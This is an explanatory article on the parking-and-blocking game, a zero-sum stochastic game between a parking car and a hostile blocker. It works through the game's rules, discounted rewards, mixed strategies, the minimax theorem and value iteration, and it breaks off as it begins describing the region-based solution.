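# The parking-and-blocking game: zero-sum conflict between two agents as a model of safety

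## What is the parking-and-blocking game?

The parking-and-blocking game is a mathematical model of a conflict between two vehicles in a small car park. The car park is a square, four units on a side, with two parking spots in known places. One vehicle tries to reach a spot and park there, while the other tries to crash into it and keep it from parking. Each vehicle covers half a unit per step when it moves. Computer scientists at Oxford and Glasgow devised the game, and *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show how a computer can work out good play for both sides.

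The model belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. It is attractive for studying safety because it turns a vague worry about whether a vehicle can get where it is going, whatever the other one does, into a question with a numerical answer.

An *agent* is the driver or program that controls one vehicle. The agent trying to park is the *parker*, and its opponent is the *blocker*. A *state* is everything at a given moment that affects what happens next: the positions of the two vehicles and which of the two spots the parker is heading for. An *action* is a move available to an agent in that state. Both agents can go up, down, left or right, and an agent that has reached a spot can also park.

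A *strategy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. It covers every position the two cars could reach, unlike a route planned at the entrance, which becomes useless once the blocker moves across it.

The *payoff* scores a whole course of play from the parker's side. It rises if the parker reaches the spot without a collision, falls if there is a crash on the way, and doesn't change for driving around. In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses, so both players can share a single payoff, which the parker tries to raise and the blocker tries to lower. The blocker gains nothing by parking, and damage to its own car doesn't count against it.

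The two agents move at the same time, each without seeing the other's choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the parker is midway between the spots and the blocker is close enough to cover either one. If the parker had to declare its move first, the blocker could follow. With simultaneous moves the blocker has to guess, which gives the parker a reason to choose at random some of the time. Game theorists call games with simultaneous moves *concurrent*. They are more realistic than games with turns, but harder to solve. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-Based Decision Making*, a 2022 overview by the same group (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues), notes that practical work on automatically checking game models had until recently kept mostly to games with turns.

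A *stochastic game* runs over many steps, and chance may affect which state comes next. An agent in such a game has to weigh a move's immediate reward against the position it leads to. In the car park, chance enters only when the parker perceives that the blocker is nearer to the parker's chosen spot and both are heading there. The parker then switches to the other spot with probability one half.

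*Discounting* makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, a number below 1. Yan and colleagues set it at 0.6, so a reward of 1,000 counts for 600 when it is one step away, 360 at two steps and 216 at three. With discounting this steep, the blocker can do harm without touching anyone, because delaying the parker by one step removes 40% of the value of parking.

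*Reinforcement learning* is another way to find a strategy. A program plays repeatedly and shifts its strategy, called a *policy*, toward whatever earned more reward. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CoPark* to teach simulated cars to park among other moving cars. Training took over four billion steps, and the same learned policy drove every car in the lot, an arrangement called *self-play*. Yan and colleagues instead use algorithms that calculate strategies from the rules of the game, and they prove that the calculation converges to the correct answer.

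### Where the game comes from

The mathematics goes back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in a retrospective also titled *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. The model has two players with opposed interests, finitely many states and finitely many actions. At every step, whatever the players choose, there is some chance that the game stops, so play eventually ends with probability 1 and the expected payoff is finite. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game* explains, every such game has a *value*, the expected payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent it from exceeding. Both players also have optimal strategies that are *stationary*, meaning that they depend on the current state and not on the history. A parker playing such a strategy can choose its move from the cars'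 current positions, without remembering earlier moves.

Shapley's stopping probability is equivalent to the discount factor. Suppose the game has a 0.4 probability of ending before each move. It is still running after *k* moves with probability 0.6^*k*, so a reward due then has an expected value of 0.6^*k* times its face value, the same as if it were discounted by 0.6 per move. Under this interpretation, a game goes through 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 positions on average, including the starting one. Because discounting shrinks later rewards so quickly, the parking game's values mostly reflect what happens when the cars are already close to each other or to a spot.

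With only one player, Shapley's game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent that acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* links these processes to machine learning, since much of reinforcement learning is about solving them. Shapley's theorem applies only to games with finitely many states, so it does not cover the parking game, where a car can start anywhere in a square and has infinitely many possible positions. Yan and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that a value exists, under conditions on how the agents perceive the lot and how the vehicles move.

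The parking comes from a separate field, traffic research. In *Parking Slot Assignment Games*, Ayala, Wolfson and colleagues (2011) start from studies of 11 large cities, where drivers took 8.1 minutes on average to find a kerbside space and their cruising made up 30% of the congestion. They wanted a phone app that would send each driver to a suitable slot, so they needed to know which slots drivers would accept.

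In their static game, every car picks one slot, once, and all cars travel at the same speed. If several pick the same slot, the closest gets it and receives a penalty equal to its distance from the slot. The others receive a penalty equal to their distance plus a large amount for ending up without a space. Ayala and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no driver gains by switching alone. They find one by matching the closest car and slot, removing both, and repeating. If cars are ranked by their distance from each slot, and slots by their distance from each car, the result is also a stable marriage, meaning that no car and slot would both get a closer match by being paired with each other instead.

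In one example from Ayala and colleagues, two cars compete for two slots. The first car is 10 units from slot A and 20 from slot B; the second is 50 from A and 80 from B. In equilibrium the first car takes A and the second drives to B, for a total distance of 90. A central planner would swap them and reduce the total to 70, but the first driver refuses because they would have to drive twice as far. Ayala and colleagues prove that with enough cars, suitably placed, the total distance when drivers choose selfishly can be any multiple of the planner's minimum.

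Still, no driver in that game wants another to fail. The first driver takes slot A because it is near, and would take it even if the second car did not exist. Yan and colleagues, who cite the static game, let the cars move step by step and respond to each other, and made one car the other's enemy.

### Why the second car is hostile

The second car aims to crash and prevent the parking because the method Yan and colleagues developed handles only zero-sum games. They were studying *neuro-symbolic* systems, in which a neural network turns sensor input into a simplified description (here, which cell of a four-by-four grid each vehicle occupies) and explicit rules then choose the action. They wanted to compute strategies for two such agents with a mathematical guarantee. They gave the first car a natural aim, to park without a crash, so the second car's aim had to be the exact opposite.

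The blocker's malice is a by-product of the mathematics and isn't based on accident statistics or surveys of what people do in car parks. The authors list games with less than total opposition as future work, which some of them had already begun. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) call the zero-sum version "too restrictive when agents have distinct objectives" and use an automated car-parking system as one of two case studies.

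Later work has reused the example only a little, usually without the hostile driver. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) keeps the square lot but has only one car, which must deal with imperfect perception instead of an opponent. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) has two agents, but its motivating example is a vehicle yielding to a pedestrian at a crossing. The overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues uses aircraft to illustrate the neuro-symbolic model.

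Research on automated parking has developed separately from the game. Wei and colleagues give each car its own assigned slot and its own reward, so no car gains from another's failure. They test on scenes rebuilt from two collections of recorded parking manoeuvres, Dragon Lake Parking and DeepScenario Open 3D, and report that their cars park successfully in about 70–85% of attempts and collide in 3–6%. They call their procedure the first for multi-car parking in which the tested car's behaviour changes what happens next and other cars can respond to it. If that is right, nobody had turned the parking-and-blocking game into a standard test four years after it first appeared. The game is a worked example of a method, and doing well in it would not mean that a car had passed a recognised safety benchmark.

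### What a blocker can stand for

The game can still be useful for thinking about safety, but the reader has to supply the interpretation, and there are at least three possible ones.

The blocker may be a real attacker. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give attackers and defenders in computer security as an example of directly opposed interests, and one can imagine the same between drivers. The zero-sum payoff is then a claim about the blocker's motives, and it may be false. Someone who stages collisions for insurance money wants to walk away unhurt, and someone guarding a space for a friend wants the space and not a crash. The payoff leaves these interests out, so the model will mispredict what both people do. It still will not overstate what the parker can secure, because the value is what the parker can guarantee against any play by the other car, whatever its driver wants.

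That last point is why a designer might model the blocker as hostile without believing that real drivers are. The designer doesn't know whether the other driver is distracted, lost, or reversing without looking. Assuming the worst covers all of these cases, provided the other car makes only moves that the model allows (a car twice as fast as the parker is outside the guarantee). The drawback is that a parker that treats every passing car as an enemy will be too cautious and give up spaces that the other driver would have left to it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report an aircraft case where this matters. Two planes that both aim for separation reach a safe configuration in less time than in the zero-sum analysis, so an analyst who ran only the hostile version would have missed a safe way out.

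In testing, engineers have one finished parking program and use a second program, the blocker, to provoke crashes that show how the first one fails. The blocker has to find the habits of this particular parker, such as a tendency to swerve left when crowded, and doesn't need to play well against parkers in general. The engineers then examine the failures it produces. Some will be uninformative, because a crash that no parker could have avoided doesn't reveal a fault in this one. Finding no failures is only weak evidence that the parker is safe, because a better tester might have found some. The closest related work that Wei and colleagues mention is a teacher–student scheme for road driving, which widens the training toward rare but safety-critical situations, though its purpose is to train the driving program rather than test it.

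Yan and colleagues did not need to choose among these readings, since any of them would have illustrated their algorithms equally well, but anyone who applies their numbers to actual vehicles does. Suppose the value at some starting position is 216. If the blocker is a true attacker, 216 is a forecast of the average outcome when both sides play their best. For a cautious designer, it is a lower bound, and results in ordinary traffic should be better. For an engineer testing a finished program, it is little help, because it describes the best possible parker and the program may be much worse.

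## How is the game defined exactly?

*Strategy synthesis for zero-sum neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games* defines a general model, the *neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game*, and the parking game is one instance of it. In this model, two agents share an environment. The environment has infinitely many possible states and a rule that gives its next state once both agents have acted.

Each agent has a finite set of actions, a finite set of local states and a finite set of percepts. A rule determines which actions are available. The *local state* records something the agent is keeping track of. A perception function turns the state of the environment into a percept, which is a simplified description of the scene. Another rule gives the probabilities of the agent's next local state.

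That last rule may use the agent's current local state, its percept and both agents' actions, but never the exact state of the environment. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an aircraft version in which the percept is an advisory from a collision-avoidance network and the local state is the pilot's trust in it. In the parking game, the percept is a pair of grid cells, and the parker's local state is the spot it is heading for. The blocker has a dummy local state that never changes.

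In each step, both agents choose an action at the same time. Each agent then gets a new local state, possibly at random, while the environment moves to its new state. Finally, the perception functions produce new percepts from the new situation.

The environment itself involves no chance, so a car always ends up where its move takes it. Yan and colleagues made this choice for simplicity, and their results still hold if a move has finitely many possible outcomes (for example, if a car sometimes skids). The theory also covers more than two agents if they form two teams with opposite aims, but it doesn't cover three or more teams, because the proofs require each state to have a single value.

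### Positions, cells and moves

The state of the environment is the exact position of each car, given as two coordinates between 0 and 4. The perception function reduces each position to one of the 16 grid cells. The simpler of its two versions rounds both coordinates up, so a car at (1.2, 1.7) is in cell (2, 2), the second column from the left and the second row from the bottom. A car exactly on a line between two cells belongs to the left or lower one. Rounding up would put a car touching the left wall in column 0, which doesn't exist, so the sensible reading is column 1.

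The other version replaces rounding with a small neural network that has one hidden layer of ten units and learns the cells from labelled examples. The network gives a probability for each of the 16 cells, and the percept is the most probable cell. The borders between the learned cells are made of straight segments but don't follow the grid exactly. The paper's worked solution and all the examples here use rounding.

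Both agents get the same percept, the pair of cells the two cars occupy. There are 16 × 16 = 256 such pairs, or 512 combinations once the parker's choice of spot is included. Yan and colleagues assume *full observability*, so each agent may base its move on the exact coordinates of both cars as well as the percept, and the blocker always knows which spot the parker is heading for. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* drops this assumption for one of the two agents.

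A move covers half a unit because cars travel at one unit of distance per unit of time and a step lasts 0.5. A car stays where it is if a move would take it out of the lot. Either agent, including the blocker, can park when its car is in a cell containing one of the two spots. The paper doesn't list a displacement for parking, but it is presumably zero, so parking lets a car stand still. In open space a car has to keep moving, but it can stay within a cell by moving back and forth, since a cell is one unit wide.

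Under these rules, a car can reach only a few positions from where it starts. A car that starts at (1.2, 1.7) can reach eight horizontal coordinates (0.2, 0.7, 1.2 and so on up to 3.7) and eight vertical ones, which makes 64 positions. The game has infinitely many states only because the cars can start anywhere.

### The switching rule and one joint move

The parker has no action for switching spots. Its choice can change only through the random redraw, which gives each spot a probability of 0.5 when the blocker looks closer to the chosen spot and both cars are approaching it. The blocker looks closer if its cell is a shorter straight-line distance from the spot's cell than the parker's cell is, counted in columns and rows.

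The paper doesn't define "approaching". Since the rule for local states can't use exact coordinates, the natural reading is that a car approaches a spot when it moves toward that spot's column or row.

Yan and colleagues give the spots' positions only in a drawing, so for a worked example, let spot A be at (2.5, 3.5), in cell (3, 4), and spot B at (0.5, 3.5), in cell (1, 4). The parker is at (1.2, 1.7) and heading for A, and the blocker is at (3.1, 1.7). The percept is therefore (2, 2) for the parker's car and (4, 2) for the blocker's. Neither cell contains a spot, so neither agent can park, and each has four actions.

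Suppose the parker goes up and the blocker goes left. Both moves approach A. Each agent's cell is one column and two rows away from A's cell, a distance of √5, or about 2.24. The blocker has to be strictly closer for a redraw, so the parker keeps A. (In exact coordinates the blocker is closer, at 1.90 units against the parker's 2.22, but the rule for local states can't use exact coordinates.) The parker arrives at (1.2, 2.2) and its cell changes from (2, 2) to (2, 3). The blocker arrives at (2.6, 1.7) and its cell changes from (4, 2) to (3, 2). This is the only possible next state.

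If the blocker instead starts one unit higher, at (3.1, 2.7), and everything else stays the same, its cell is (4, 3), one column and one row from A's, a distance of about 1.41. The blocker is now closer to A, and the same two moves again bring the cars toward A. The cars are certain to end up at (1.2, 2.2) and (2.6, 2.7), but the parker may still want A or switch to B, each with probability 0.5. Switching would help the parker, because its new cell is nearer to B than the blocker's is.

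The parker can try to trigger a redraw by driving toward a spot that the blocker is closer to, but the blocker must approach it too. The blocker can always prevent the redraw, for example by moving away. It can also wait inside the chosen spot's cell, where no move counts as approaching, so the parker's choice stays fixed. Once the parker is in its chosen cell, the blocker can't be closer, so the choice can't be redrawn while the parker stays there.

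A parker that could name either spot at every step would do at least as well as this one, because it could always name the spot it was about to reach. The switching rule restricts the parker, and a driver who is free to take any empty space is better off than the parker in the game.

### Rewards and the discounted sum

The reward in each state depends only on the two cells and the parker's current choice of spot.

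| Parker's car | Blocker in the same cell | Blocker in another cell |
|---|---|---|
| In the chosen spot's cell | 500 | 1,000 |
| In any other cell | −1,000 | 0 |

A crash here means both cars are in the same cell, whether or not they touch. Parking in the unchosen spot earns nothing. For example, a parker heading for A can stop in B's cell and take the park action there, but it receives 0, or −1,000 if the blocker joins it.

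Let *r*(*k*) be the reward in the state after *k* moves, with *r*(0) for the starting state. The payoff of a whole course of play is

*r*(0) + 0.6 × *r*(1) + 0.6² × *r*(2) + 0.6³ × *r*(3) + …

and the sum never ends. The general definition also allows rewards for actions, but in the parking game these are all zero, so driving costs the parker nothing except time.

The parker keeps collecting reward for as long as it stays in its chosen cell. If it holds the cell undisturbed from the start, it receives 1,000 + 600 + 360 + …, which adds up to 1,000/(1 − 0.6) = 2,500. It receives the same total if it moves around inside the cell instead of taking the park action.

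A parker that needs *j* moves to reach the cell, and meets no trouble, gets 2,500 × 0.6^*j*. In the worked example, the parker starts five moves from A's cell, so it would get about 194. After it goes up, it is four moves away and would get 324. If the redraw then gives it B, it is only three moves away and would get 540. The longest trips, between opposite corner cells, can take 12 moves, and a 12-move trip is worth only about 5.

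### What a crash costs

Crashes don't end the game either. Two cars in the same cell can drive on at the next step, and a crash affects only the reward for that step. If the cars stay together outside the chosen cell, the parker loses 1,000 at every step. If they do so forever from the start, the parker's total is −2,500. Every payoff therefore lies between −2,500 and 2,500.

A parker can crash on the way to its chosen cell and still end with a positive total. Suppose it shares a cell with the blocker after one move, reaches its chosen cell after two, and occupies it alone from then on. The crash subtracts 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 and the parking adds 0.36 × 2,500 = 900, for a total of 300. If a crash ended the game, the same collision would leave the parker with −600.

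Some collisions don't count, because the rewards depend on where the cars are after each move and not on the path between. For example, if the parker is at (1.7, 1.7) and the blocker is half a unit to its right, at (2.2, 1.7), they swap places when the parker moves right and the blocker moves left. Real cars would hit each other head-on, but in the game they are in different cells before and after the move, so the parker loses nothing.

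The blocker can also arrive after the parker has settled in. Suppose that the parker is in its chosen cell from the start, the blocker enters after *k* steps, and both stay for good. The parker receives 1,000 per step before the blocker arrives and 500 per step afterwards. Compared with being left alone, it loses 500 per step from step *k* onward, and those losses add up to 0.6^*k* × 500/(1 − 0.6) = 1,250 × 0.6^*k*. Its total is

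2,500 − 1,250 × 0.6^*k*.

If the blocker is there from the start, this comes to 1,250. If it arrives after one step, the total is 1,750, after two steps 2,050, and after three 2,230. The blocker has to arrive early, because three steps of undisturbed parking give the parker about 89% of the maximum.

The strangest entry in the table is the 500 that the parker gains from a collision inside the chosen cell. If the two agents collide just outside the cell's border, the parker loses 1,000. The blocker can't keep the parker out by reaching the cell first and staying there, because the parker can drive in beside it and collect 500 per step, for a total of 1,250 counted from the parker's arrival. To make the parker's payoff negative, the blocker has to collide with it before the parker reaches the cell.

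The value 500 is arbitrary in one sense, because adding the same constant to all four rewards changes every payoff by the same amount and leaves both agents' best strategies unchanged. For example, subtracting 500 from each reward would make a crash in the chosen cell worth 0 and driving around worth −500 per step. But the order of the four outcomes is not arbitrary. Whatever constant is added, the parker still prefers crashing in its spot to driving around safely outside it.

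That ordering is hard to defend as a description of safe driving, though it may suit a fight over a parking space. To count every crash as a failure, one could replace the 500 with −1,000. The total when the blocker arrives after *k* steps would then be 2,500 − 5,000 × 0.6^*k*, which is −2,500 if the blocker is there from the start, −500 if it arrives after one step and 700 if it arrives after two. A parker that expects the blocker to come might then do better to stay out of the spot.

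## Why must both cars be unpredictable?

The parker's best move depends on what the blocker is about to do, and vice versa. If the parker always makes the same choice in the same position, a blocker that has watched it a few times, or has read its program, can wait in the right place. If the blocker is predictable, the parker can go where the blocker won't be.

Penalty kicks in soccer work the same way. The textbook section *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* uses them to show that a learning program should not settle on a *deterministic* strategy, one that leaves nothing to chance, because the other player can exploit it. In 1994, Michael Littman used a simulated soccer game to test learning programs for this weakness.

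### One choice between two spots

An invented example, much simpler than the game Yan and colleagues solve, shows how much randomness each side needs. The parker and the blocker simultaneously commit to one of two spots, the parker to park there and the blocker to guard it. Play then ends with a park or a crash. At the near spot, the parker scores 1,000 for parking and −1,000 for crashing. The far spot takes one more step to reach, so discounting shrinks these scores to 600 and −600.

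| | Blocker guards near spot | Blocker guards far spot |
|---|---|---|
| Parker goes to near spot | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Parker goes to far spot | 600 | −600 |

Game theorists call a table like this a *matrix game*. If the parker is sure to go near, the blocker should guard the near spot. But then the parker should go far, so the blocker should guard the far spot, and the parker should go near again. Von Stengel's *Equilibrium Computation in Games* gives another two-by-two game with no stable way to play deterministically.

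If the blocker can foresee the parker's choice, the parker does best to choose the far spot and gets −600. If the parker can foresee the blocker's choice, the blocker does best to guard the near spot, and the parker gets 600. Foreseeing the other's choice, rather than having one's own foreseen, is therefore worth 1,200 to either player.

Now let the parker go near with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is

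- −1,000*p* + 600(1 − *p*) = 600 − 1,600*p* if the blocker guards the near spot
- 1,000*p* − 600(1 − *p*) = 1,600*p* − 600 if the blocker guards the far spot

The blocker will choose whichever is lower. As *p* rises, one falls and the other climbs, so the parker does best where they are equal. Both are 0 at *p* = 1,200/3,200 = 0.375.

If the blocker guards the near spot with probability *q*, the parker expects 1,000 − 2,000*q* from going near and 1,200*q* − 600 from going far. Both are again 0 at *q* = 0.5. The parker can therefore guarantee an average of 0, and the blocker can prevent it from averaging more, so the value of the game is 0. This is an average over parks and crashes, so it doesn't mean crashes are rare.

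The blocker gains nothing from knowing that *p* is 0.375, but it must not learn the result of the draw before it commits. The parker could draw its spot the night before, as long as it kept the result secret.

### Why the parker prefers the worse spot

The parker goes to the far spot 62.5% of the time, although the near one is worth more, because the blocker also has more to gain at the near spot. If the parker picked each spot half the time, the blocker could hold it to −200 by always guarding the near one. The parker therefore has to choose the near spot less often, until guarding it is no better for the blocker than guarding the far one. This happens when 1,000*p* equals 600(1 − *p*), which again gives 0.375.

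Raising the parker's payoff for an unguarded near spot makes the effect stronger. If that payoff were 2,000, with the other three unchanged, the parker would go to the near spot only about 29% of the time. The blocker would guard it about 62% of the time, and the game's value would rise to about 143. The parker would gain mainly because the blocker, by guarding the near spot more, would leave the far spot open more often.

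When the blocker guards each spot half the time, the parker averages 0 from either one. The parker could therefore always go near without doing any worse, until the blocker noticed and began guarding the near spot every time. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* offers this as one explanation of why learning programs can keep cycling through strategies in such games. One program drifts away from its equilibrium strategy because there is no immediate penalty, and the other then changes its own strategy to exploit this.

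The parker can get the probability slightly wrong without losing much. Its worst-case average payoff falls by 16 for each percentage point that *p* is away from 0.375. A parker that goes near 40% of the time loses at most 40 on average, compared with 1,000 for one that always goes near.

### The minimax theorem

In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every matrix game has a solution of this kind, however many actions each side has, provided the number is finite. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, reports that the mathematician Émile Borel had suspected otherwise. The result is the *minimax theorem*. Let *a*(*i*, *j*) be the parker's payoff when it takes action *i* and the blocker takes action *j*. The theorem guarantees a single number *v*, probabilities *x*(*i*) for the parker and probabilities *y*(*j*) for the blocker such that

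- Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) *x*(*i*) ≥ *v*, summing over *i*, for every action *j* of the blocker
- Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) *y*(*j*) ≤ *v*, summing over *j*, for every action *i* of the parker

The number *v* is the game's *value*, and the two sets of probabilities are *optimal* strategies. These strategies form an *equilibrium* because neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Minimax principle* describes both this stability and each player's guarantee.

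A parker that keeps to 0.375 has a guaranteed average, but it does not exploit the blocker's mistakes. If the blocker in the two-spot game guards the near spot every time, this parker still averages 0, when it could get 600 by always going far. Always going far would make it predictable, though, which is dangerous if the blocker was only pretending to make a mistake.

Raghavan illustrates the theorem with a card game. One player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. The other guesses, hears "high" or "low" after a wrong guess, and pays one unit for each guess. Without randomising, the player who picks the card can guarantee receiving only 1, while the guesser can't guarantee paying less than 2. If they randomise, both can guarantee an average of 1.8. Guessing 2 first is the guesser's best opening, so the player who picks the card chooses 2 only a fifth of the time. Like the near spot, it is the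 option used least because it is the obvious place for the opponent to look.

Raghavan's proof uses a rule for adjusting any pair of mixed strategies. The rule raises the probability of every action that would do better against the opponent's current strategy than the player's current mix does on average, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one pair of strategies unchanged.

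That pair is an equilibrium. Each player's mix includes at least one action that does no better than the mix's average, so the rule adds nothing to that action's probability. If the rule raised the probability of any other action, rescaling would lower this one's, and the pair would change. Since the pair doesn't change, no action does better than the mix. Brouwer's theorem proves that the pair exists but doesn't give a way to find it. We can find it with *linear programming*, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear conditions, here *v* under the inequalities above.

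Some positions don't require randomness. Suppose a crash in the chosen spot still earns half the reward, as it does in Yan and colleagues' game, and the far spot is two steps further away instead of one. The parker then gets 1,000 for the near spot, or 500 if it is guarded, and 360 for the far spot, or 180 if it is guarded. The parker should choose the near spot whatever the blocker does, so the blocker should guard it, and both could announce their choices in advance. The 500 is the lowest payoff in its row and the highest in its column, which makes it a *saddle point*. The cars need to be unpredictable only where there is no saddle point.

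### From one choice to many steps

In the full parking game, most moves lead to another position, where both agents have to choose again. A matrix game for the current position therefore needs to include what the next position is worth. Suppose someone has guessed the value *V* of every state. The entry for a pair of actions in state *s* is then

*r*(*s*) + 0.6 × (the average of *V* over the possible next states)

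where *r*(*s*) is the immediate reward. There is only one next state unless the parker may switch spots.

Solving this matrix game gives a new number for *s*. The *minimax operator*, written *T*, does this in every state, turning the guess *V* into a new guess *TV*. A correct guess stays the same, so the true value satisfies *V* = *TV*. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, calls these conditions the Shapley equations. The value appears on both sides, but applying *T* repeatedly solves them.

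Suppose we change the two-spot game so that a parker that finds its spot guarded can turn back without crashing, and one step later both cars are where they started. Let *V* be the value of the game from this starting position. The −1,000 and −600 entries both become 0.6*V*, and the other entries stay at 1,000 and 600. If we guess that *V* = 0, the matrix game has value 375. Using 375 as the next guess for *V* gives about 478, and further rounds give 504, 511 and 513, approaching the exact value of about 513.4.

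At that value, the parker heads for the near spot about 30% of the time and the blocker guards it about 70% of the time. The blocker guards the near spot more often than before because blocking now only delays the parker, and a delay hurts the parker more where the prize is larger. The value is positive because the parker no longer risks a crash.

### Why the repetition converges

The method works from any starting guess because each round shrinks the error. If two guesses differ by at most *d* in any state, averaging over next states can't widen the difference, and discounting multiplies it by 0.6, so the entries of the two matrix games differ by at most 0.6*d*.

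The values of the two matrix games also differ by at most 0.6*d*. A strategy that guarantees the parker *v* in one game guarantees at least *v* − 0.6*d* in the other, and the same reasoning applies to the blocker. The two new guesses are therefore within 0.6*d* of each other in every state. Mathematicians call an operator like this a *contraction*, and *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) gives the discount factor as an upper limit on the fraction of the difference that can remain.

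It follows that there can't be two different solutions, because applying *T* would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. It also follows that the error shrinks by at least 40% per round. A starting guess of 0 is wrong by at most 2,500, the limit on payoffs in the parking game, so the error is at most about 15 after 10 rounds and below 0.1 after 20. In the standoff, the error falls faster, by about three-quarters per round, because the game continues only when the blocker has guessed correctly.

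If the first guess is 0, the guess after *n* rounds is the value of a game that counts only the rewards in the first *n* states.

### What Yan and colleagues prove

The argument above is straightforward for finitely many states. With infinitely many, a value function or strategy could vary so wildly from point to point that the average payoff is undefined. In *Strategy synthesis for zero-sum neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic games*, Yan and colleagues rule this out by allowing only *Borel measurable* functions, which are a very broad class. They also require perception and rewards to be constant within each of finitely many regions, as they are with grid cells, and put a similar regularity condition on the moves.

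Their Theorem 1 establishes that any discounted zero-sum game of this type has a value in every state, that this value is the only solution of *V* = *TV*, and that it is bounded and Borel measurable. Most of the proof consists of checking that the game meets the conditions of an earlier theorem by Kumar and Shiau for games with infinitely many states. Yan and colleagues add that repeatedly applying *T* to any bounded, measurable starting guess converges to this value.

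The theorem doesn't establish which side is better off. The value can be negative, and a parker that starts in a bad enough position has a negative expected payoff even with perfect play.

### Why the cars don't need to remember

A driver can't do better against an optimal opponent by studying it and basing each move on everything that has happened so far. Suppose that in every state the parker plays an optimal strategy for the matrix game built from the true value. Then, whatever the blocker does, the parker's immediate reward plus 0.6 times the expected value of the next state is at least the value of the current state.

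The same inequality holds at every later state. Combining *n* of these inequalities shows that the parker's expected rewards so far, plus 0.6^*n* times the expected value of the state it has reached, are at least the value of the starting state. Values never exceed 2,500, so the last term approaches zero as *n* grows, and the parker's expected total is at least the starting value. This is true whether or not the blocker has a memory. The same reasoning applies to the blocker, so both sides have optimal strategies that depend only on the present state.

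Both agents must be able to see that state, a condition that *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games* (2018) traces to Shapley. If a car could not see where the other one was, remembering earlier sightings would help it. Renault shows that optimal play in a game with a fixed number of steps may also depend on how many are left, so a parker might take a chance just before the end that it would have refused earlier.

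Discounting is also essential, as the Big Match shows. In each round of this game, one player chooses whether to stop or continue while the opponent picks left or right. Stopping earns the first player a payoff of 1 in that round and every later one if the opponent picked left, and 0 forever if the opponent picked right. Continuing earns 0 for the round against left and 1 against right. With any discount factor, the value of the game is one half, and the players can achieve it without remembering earlier rounds.

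But Renault explains that no single strategy based only on the current state and the round number can guarantee an average above 0 over any sufficiently long game. Blackwell and Ferguson found in 1968 that a player who also remembers past moves can guarantee almost one half. Their strategy is more likely to stop when the opponent has often played left, and rarely stops when the opponent has often played right.

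Renault also points out that a single decision-maker doesn't need to randomise. With no opponent, each matrix game has only one column, so the player can choose the best entry. A parker alone in the lot could therefore follow a fixed rule, even if chance affected where its moves took it.

### What if there are several equilibria?

A game has only one value, but Raghavan notes that a player can have more than one optimal strategy. Suppose the blocker in the two-spot game can guard the near spot from the left or the right with the same effect. It still has to guard that spot half the time, but it can split that time between the two sides in any proportion. Similarly, if two equally long routes lead to the far spot, the parker can split its trips there between them in any proportion. The game then has infinitely many equilibria.

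In some games this would be a serious problem. Suppose two drivers meet head-on in a narrow lane and both want to avoid a collision. They pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, so both arrangements are equilibria. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash, even though each is playing their part in an equilibrium.

This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees the game's value, *v*. The lecture notes *Two player zero sum games* explain this connection. Suppose the parker uses a strategy from one equilibrium and the blocker uses a strategy from another. The parker's strategy earns at least *v* whatever the blocker does, and the blocker's strategy allows at most *v* whatever the parker does, so together they give exactly *v*. Neither player can gain by switching, so this pair is also an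 equilibrium.

The same is true over many steps. According to *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games*, any optimal pairs for each state's matrix game combine into an optimal pair for the whole game. The parker's designers can therefore compute one optimal strategy and install it without knowing which optimal strategy the blocker uses. They also don't need to coordinate the parker's choice in one position with its choice in another.

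## How is the game solved when the cars can be anywhere, and what play results?

Value iteration repeatedly applies the minimax operator and solves a matrix game for every state in every round. In the parking game, each car can be anywhere in a square, so there are infinitely many states and no computer could finish even one round.

Yan and colleagues get around this by grouping positions into finitely many *regions* and keeping one value per region. The computer picks any position in a region, solves the matrix game there, and uses the answer for the whole region. This is correct only if every position in the region has the same matrix game, and much of the algorithm is designed to ensure that.

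### Cutting the cells into regions

Each starting region combines a pair of grid cells, one for each car, with a chosen spot. Within a region, the percept, the available actions and the reward are the same everywhere, but what happens next can differ. For example, the parker is in column 1 whether it is 0.3 or 0.8 units from the left wall. Moving right takes it from 0.3 to 0.8, which is still in column 1, but from 0.8 to 1.3, which is in column 2. If the blocker is about to enter column 2, the two starting positions have different values even though the percept is the same.

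The algorithm cuts each cell according to where the moves lead. Along the horizontal axis, the cell edges are at 1, 2 and 3. A move to the right crosses an edge if the car starts less than half a unit to its left, which gives cuts at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A move to the left crosses an edge if the car starts within half a unit to its right, which gives cuts at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Counting the original edges, seven distinct cuts divide the axis into eight intervals, each half a unit long.

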